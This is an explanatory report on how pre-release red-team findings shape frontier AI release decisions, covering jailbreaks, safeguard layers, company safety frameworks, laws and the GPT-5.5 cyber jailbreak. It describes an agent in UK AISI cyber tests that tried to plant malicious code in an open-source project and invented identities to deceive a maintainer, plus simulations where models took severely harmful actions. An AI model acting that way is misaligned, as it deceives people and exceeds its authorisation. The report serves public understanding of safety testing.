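# Pre-release red-team findings on frontier AI models: their role in release decisions and how they are reported

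## What red-teaming is and where it falls before a release

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model, by hand or with software, to find harmful abilities, bad behaviour and weak protections. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American simulations kept the colours during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency brought the method into computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI had heard of red-teaming before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

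The leading AI companies now red-team their large models before release. This work produces findings, each of which records what the model did, under what conditions and how often. Companies use the findings to help decide whether and how to release the model. They also publish some of them in the system card, a document released with the model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards (anything that keeps the model from giving harmful help).

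### What the testers want to know

Red-teamers ask what a model can do with its safeguards off, whether the safeguards hold, and how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. These questions are easy to confuse, but a figure for one is little evidence about the others.

To measure raw ability, testers want the model at its most capable. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, places this testing after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds protections. Testers may use any tool that fits the attacker they have in mind, including further training of the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)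 models with reduced safeguards or none for this purpose. Related studies measure capability gain, or uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with tools already available. One group works with the model and a control group has only web search. Both attempt the same task, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol, and the difference between their results is the gain.

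Once the protections are in place, testers run other tests to see whether they can get past them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating these tests whenever the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, or gives the model a new tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company policies commonly follow the same order, with a capability test first and then a check of the risk that remains. Neither result is very informative without the other, because an attacker gains little by breaking the safeguards of a model that knows little about pathogens, and a company might tolerate a dangerous ability if an attacker would need months to reach it.

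Another kind of test looks for behaviour that nobody asked for. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had switched on internet access and disabled Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so the runs did not resemble commercial use. In a later simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. AISI's 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's 80% differ at least partly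 because the two tests used different set-ups and definitions of harm. Neither number measures how often the model misbehaves in general, and Anthropic cautioned that its test does not predict real-world behaviour.

### Jailbreaks and layers of safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the think tank CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and narrow if it works for only one or a few. AISI's researchers use "universal" a little differently. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information across the many exchanges a harmful project needs, rather than a single toxic reply.

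A technique that gets a model to answer most questions about cyberattacks, and nothing else, is broader than "one or a few prompts" but hardly universal in the everyday sense. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, in AI Frontiers, points out that even limited jailbreaks can be dangerous in high-risk fields.

Developers use several layers of safeguards because any single one can fail. The table lists the usual layers. Its last column covers models that anyone can download and draws on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

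| Layer | How it works | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer removes dangerous material, so the model never learns it | Remains, though a user can supply the missing material |
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Remains at first, but a little further training can strip it out |
| Safety classifiers | Smaller AI systems check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous | Gone, since users can run the model without them |
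| Access limits | Only approved users can reach the model or its riskier abilities | Gone |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for misuse and close accounts | Gone, since the developer cannot see the use |

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how automated systems and human reviewers monitor for biological misuse. Offenders can lose their accounts, and in egregious cases the company may notify the police. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds the category of maintenance, which covers whatever keeps the other layers effective as new jailbreaks appear.

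A safeguard "holds" if breaking it currently takes a lot of effort. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried, but that the effort required had changed a great deal. One model fell in about 10 minutes to an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Effort also varied by subject within a single model, from about ten minutes for some harmful subjects to about five hours for biological misuse. Davies credits targeted spending by the companies and sees little effect from models simply becoming smarter. A month later, by CNAS's account, testers spent more than 1,700 hours red-teaming Anthropic's defences and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. In February, AISI produced a stronger method of attack.

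### Who does the testing

A company's own staff get access to the model first and usually know its safeguards best. But they work for the company that wants to release it, which is one reason to bring in outside testers.

Some of those outsiders are contractors. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. Majumdar and colleagues think this view is too narrow, and want red teams to also question the product's purpose, the organisation behind it and the setting in which people will use it.

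Non-profits also test models. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) among the independent organisations that have tested its models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, red-teams safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, bring knowledge of weapons, intelligence and national security that companies mostly lack. AISI says it tests models to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased. That month CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the parties had renegotiated the 2024 agreements.

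These testers can receive far more information and access than an ordinary attacker would have. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reported giving them prototypes of its safeguards, design documents, known weaknesses and real-time classifier scores. That access speeds up the search for attacks, so an attack that took AISI a day might take an outsider much longer or never succeed.

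Outside testers' access depends on the developer's consent, however. Ticong reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, although AISI had tested its predecessor. Outside tests can also go wrong. After a notice from AISI in August 2026 about a cyber evaluation, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stop conditions with third parties.

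### One finding, from discovery to system card

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model in four weeks. Larkfield and its numbers are invented.

A contractor attacking the biology safeguards finds a way of prompting the model that gets it to answer 34 of 50 questions it should refuse. She records the prompts, settings and model version, and sends them to Larkfield's safeguards team. Many weaknesses are never reported. Testers may have too few days, or a version that differs from the one the company will ship, and Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing covers only English.

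Larkfield's staff then try to reproduce the result. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and this time the attack works on 27 of the 50 questions. Someone who knows biology has to read the answers, because a model that has stopped refusing can still be wrong. Comparing them with answers from an unguarded version of the model helps. Anthropic gave government testers such versions partly so that they could score harmful output precisely. At this step, the team could run the attack under slightly different conditions, see it fail and wrongly dismiss the report as a fluke.

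Safety staff and specialists next judge how serious the finding is, perhaps using a published severity scale. Even expert testers misjudge this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. The team found two software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, CAISI combined them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combination succeeded about half the time. Larkfield has the further problem that a high rating could make it miss its launch date.

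The engineers must choose between blocking this one technique, which takes two days, and redesigning the safeguard, which takes three weeks. Anthropic faced a similar choice when government testers brought it a universal jailbreak, and it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A hasty fix can also block too much. CNAS notes that defenders facing strong attacks often end up refusing harmless requests.

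The contractor who found the vulnerability is probably the best person to re-test the fix, with permission to vary her attack. Rerunning only the old prompts would show whether Larkfield had blocked them, but not whether variations still worked. From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker before they found one. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without such fixes and re-tests "merely a performative exercise". Four weeks leave Larkfield time for perhaps two rounds of fixing and re-testing.

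Larkfield's executives now decide whether and how to release the model, using the company's safety framework, its written policy on which test results require which protections. They can release the model as planned or with stronger safeguards. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold, the level of danger at which stronger protections are required. The executives can also restrict access to approved users. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* dates this practice from April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each limited a cyber-capable model to vetted security partners. Finally, they can delay the release or decide against it, as Meta's framework prescribes for a model it rates as high risk.

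A company does not always make the release decision alone. In June 2026, OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its next model at the government's request, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

Larkfield delays the release by ten days and ships with the quick fix. In its system card, the company reports in a single sentence that outside testers identified a weakness in the biology safeguards, which it has since addressed. The company is right to leave out the prompts, but it could have included the 34 of 50 figure, the number of days the contractor had and the result of the re-test without helping an attacker much. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the flaw was trivial or serious.

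### Why the same finding is worth less after release

If the contractor had found her jailbreak a month after launch, Larkfield would have had fewer choices. Before release, a company can still change the model, its safeguards, who gets access or the release date, and the public has not yet had a chance to misuse the model. After release, an attacker may already know the technique, and customers have built on the product.

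Finding flaws only after release is a real but limited loss when the model runs on the company's own servers. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI fixed the reported flaws within one business day. Some flaws can only be found after release because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, so AISI recommends regular reassessment.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. A corrected version protects only those who choose to install it. A single skilled team can remove the model's refusals and post the result for everyone else. Even methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

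For these reasons, the work has to be done in the weeks before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that a release can't be reversed, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists a deployment's reversibility among the factors that determine when to test. The tests also change. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights after retraining them, and to use a lower threshold for withholding an open-weight model than a closed one.

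They also favour release in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This seems to be unusual, or at least seldom documented. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed developers' technical reports and found none that described staged deployment.

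There are serious reasons to release weights anyway. Outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than a closed one, defenders can run it on their own machines, and a model that only repeats what is easy to get elsewhere adds little risk. How much risk it adds depends on what else is available when it is released. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. By those figures, the release gave attackers little they could not already download, but downloadable models were also almost level with the ones companies guard most closely.

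The US government has so far focused on closed models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a US order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the security review, which officials and technology companies met to finalise in August 2026, applies only to closed models. It therefore excludes open models, which nobody can repair after release.

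## Company rules and laws on what a test result must change

Under most safety frameworks, the company names a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, lists the protections required if it has, and assigns someone to make the decision. METR proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting a release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

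### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production of a threat without human help |
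| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

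For the High biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore count as High even if a rival's free model already offers the same help.

OpenAI gathers evidence in up to two rounds. It first runs every covered model through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. No score is decisive, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

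OpenAI must tighten security while developing a model rated High and, before releasing it, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A High rating for self-improvement requires only the tighter security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development", even if it never plans to release the model, until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

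OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and a separate report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Only the board has authority over the chief executive in this process. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

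### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. It has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- It can stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- An organisation relies on it so heavily, and gives it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
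- It can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

None of the four is about cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the 2025 version covered.

Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, saying the field is moving too fast. Instead, it argues its case in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, gives the evidence from capability and behaviour tests, and estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. A new model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets its own analysis at release.

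For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections or better ones. These include safety classifiers, vetting of users exempted from them, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks) and security against theft of the model. Crossing the research threshold requires further measures, such as logging all critical AI development and having AI systems search the logs for problems. Anthropic must also become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached a version of that goal for chemical and biological weapons in October 2026, using an automated red-teaming system.

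Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Report and any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are risky anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review.

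### What version 3 changed

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to pause if its protections were not ready for the next level of ability. The 2025 version still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the more demanding standards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The second is when every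 rival with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it has passed the automated research threshold, so a model that helped novices make biological weapons would not trigger either promise unless it had also passed that threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, so on this view the old promise was less firm than it looked.

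The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does little to reduce the risk from the others. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up an unconditional promise in anticipation of a conflict, and outsiders lost a simple way to check whether it was keeping its word.

In return, version 3 added Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It also requires Anthropic to get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

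The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a half-yearly report card from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains the sharpest criticism. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
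| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute called on Anthropic to reverse version 3's "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, which suggests that they thought poorly of the whole field.

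Anthropic can still choose to pause, and version 3.1 made explicit that it may stop development or release in cases the policy does not cover. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's latest steps as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose when to end it.

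### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets them by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Misuse covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the first weapons level, which a model reaches if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

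Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a given capability level. If that level concerns misuse, the company then develops safeguards and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company governance body must accept the safety case before general release.

The framework is vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's about who that body is. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which part of the company, if any, can stop a release independently of the executives, and it recommended a named risk officer and an independent audit. An outsider could at least name the people responsible for weighing a red-team finding at OpenAI or Anthropic.

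### Where judgement enters

Some of the discretion favours caution. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". It applied this standard to Astra, which in September became its first model with a Critical rating (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the company still decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a threshold, and the evidence gets harder to interpret as models improve. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

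Whether a company has met a threshold can depend on how it frames the question, as events in November 2026 show. METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Four days later, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the newer model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.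 But a reader who saw only the system card would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic considered the threshold unmet.

Release decisions also depend heavily on terms that the companies leave undefined. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk, while Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". Neither policy gives an attack success rate above which a model can't be released. OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, but it chooses the target case by case. There is a decent reason not to fix a number, since it would soon be out of date and a company could meet it by choosing easier tests. But without one, two honest people could read the same red-team report and disagree about whether the policy allowed the release.

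A company's requirements can also depend on what its rivals do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind has similarly written that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them. Such a clause makes sense for a single company, because withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every leading company has one, a single careless release could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards each time, but it could lower them again after another such release.

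Finally, the companies can rewrite the rules. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026 and revised the automated research threshold in two of the four updates after version 3.0. Under the July definition, the threshold is not met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it far faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The definition may well be better, but the company changed it only four months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

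OpenAI has had the opposite problem, with a framework that fell behind its models. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as forthcoming. The company had already added protections beyond its written policy, including a two-week pause in some training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to make that a rule.

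### What the law requires

Governments have mostly required companies to test, publish and report, and have left the release decision to them. The table lists the main duties of large developers.

| Rule | What the company must do | To whom, and how fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Red-team the model, judge whether its risks are acceptable, write a framework and a model report, report serious incidents | EU AI Office; model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
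| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | The public, by release; the state's emergency office within 15 days of an incident, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents | A new state office, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
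| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Share previews of powerful closed models, on request | Federal government, before release | None, since sharing is voluntary |
| White House accord of September 29, 2026 | Set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | By December 31, 2026 | None, since the commitments are voluntary |

The European rules go furthest. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks they pose to society at large. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the law. Signatories sort each risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw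 it until they have dealt with the problem. The company makes this judgement first, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask for its restriction or recall, and fine a developer that refuses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds. The law sets no threshold itself. In effect, the state can penalise a company for breaking its own promises or for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A company can amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

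OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by keeping their legal commitments in separate documents. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its work on the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The legal document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of control. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable risk levels", which OpenAI sets itself. California would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework than one in the legal document.

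The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law.

The federal measures depend on cooperation. The June order asks for a preview of 30 days, according to R&D World's headline. Under the accord, whose dates come from the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for having auditors in place. Amodei writes that the accord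 also favours steps like Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval, rather than just a preview, before a company released an advanced model. None of the proposals had become law by December 4, 2026.

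### Whether a jailbreak can force a company to withhold a model

Under the company policies and laws described here, a jailbreak alone is not a reason to withhold a model. The example of Larkfield, the invented company whose model answered 34 of 50 forbidden biology questions, shows why.

If Larkfield had adopted OpenAI's framework and rated its model High in biology, it would have to show that its safeguards dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm. It could argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch an attacker in time, or that only people it trusted had access. The jailbreak would rule out the first argument but not the other two. If those also failed, Larkfield would have to fix the problem before release, unless its chief executive judged the remaining risk acceptable and the board let that decision stand.

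Under Anthropic's policy, the test would be whether attackers could "reliably, sustainably circumvent" the safeguards. A technique that Larkfield could block in two days might not count as sustainable, but a universal jailbreak that survived repeated fixes almost certainly would. Even if the safeguards failed this test, the strict standard is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but makes no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. Its older policy was firmer. From October 2024, a model that needed the stronger protections had to pass intensive red-teaming before general release.

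Under SB 53, Larkfield would have to follow any rules its own framework set for such a finding and summarise its risk assessment when it released the model. It would not have to report the jailbreak as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The European Code comes closest to requiring a company to withhold a model. If the jailbreak made the risk unacceptable, Larkfield could not put the model on the market until it had reduced that risk. But the Code does not specify how many harmful answers make a risk unacceptable, and Larkfield would be the first to decide whether this one was.

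A government can also act outside these rules. In June 2026, after a reported jailbreak, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to have Claude Fable 5 suspended. The Future of Life Institute says the directive cited national security.

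## GPT-5.5 and the time given to outside testers

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, with a High rating for cybersecurity. At that rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards for release. AISI had broken the cyber safeguards during testing, and OpenAI launched the model before AISI could confirm that the fix worked.

### The jailbreak and the repair

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The card does not give the number of requests. All of them concerned cyberattacks, so the result does not show whether the jailbreak would have worked on other topics, such as biological weapons.

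The jailbreak mattered because the model was good at hacking. AISI had access to both a near-final version and one that refused less. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks when given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thought would take an expert 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's cautions that the simulations had no active defenders and that ordinary users could not necessarily get the same results. The second caution applies only while the model's safeguards work.

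Six hours was near the upper end of the times AISI reported for other models in December 2025, but anyone who found such a technique could pass it on. CNAS connects the result to a stronger automated attack method that AISI developed in February 2026, but does not say that AISI used it here.

OpenAI responded with "several updates to the safeguard stack", but the system card does not describe those updates. According to the card, the stack combines trained refusal and account monitoring with a fast classifier that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model that reads those and blocks high-risk answers. For this release, OpenAI extended the blocking to large-scale searches for software flaws and to attacks that chain several flaws, unless the user belonged to its programme for verified defenders. The card does not connect any of this to AISI's finding, so an outsider cannot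 tell whether OpenAI blocked one technique or repaired the weakness behind it.

AISI tried to check the result but could not, because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". Other outside red-teamers tested later configurations before launch, and OpenAI reports that the final one blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". The card describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so OpenAI's statement could be true even if AISI's jailbreak still worked.

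OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from an internal version of the same safeguards report that the protections sufficiently minimised the risk. The company's framework did not require it to wait for AISI. The card does not explain why OpenAI did not send a corrected version and delay the launch for the few days a second attempt might have taken.

In its launch announcement, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026), OpenAI promised "our strongest set of safeguards to date". The system card covered the jailbreak and the failed check in four sentences near the end. AISI had published its own account by April 30, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it. Citing that account, The Decoder reported the same sequence of a jailbreak, several updates and no verification.

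This was a fuller disclosure than the single sentence from Larkfield, the invented company. Readers learned how long the attack took, how much it unlocked and that the re-test had failed, but they still had no independent evidence about the safeguards they were getting. "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word," Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) said the day after the launch. It acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring added protection. That concession seems fair, since nobody showed that the repair had failed.

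### How long outside testers get

The system card gives no dates for AISI's work, but it does for SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, which had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists other testing periods that companies and testers have stated. An AI model did much of the compiling, with human spot checks, and the list omits the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

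| Model | Release | Tester | Stated window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
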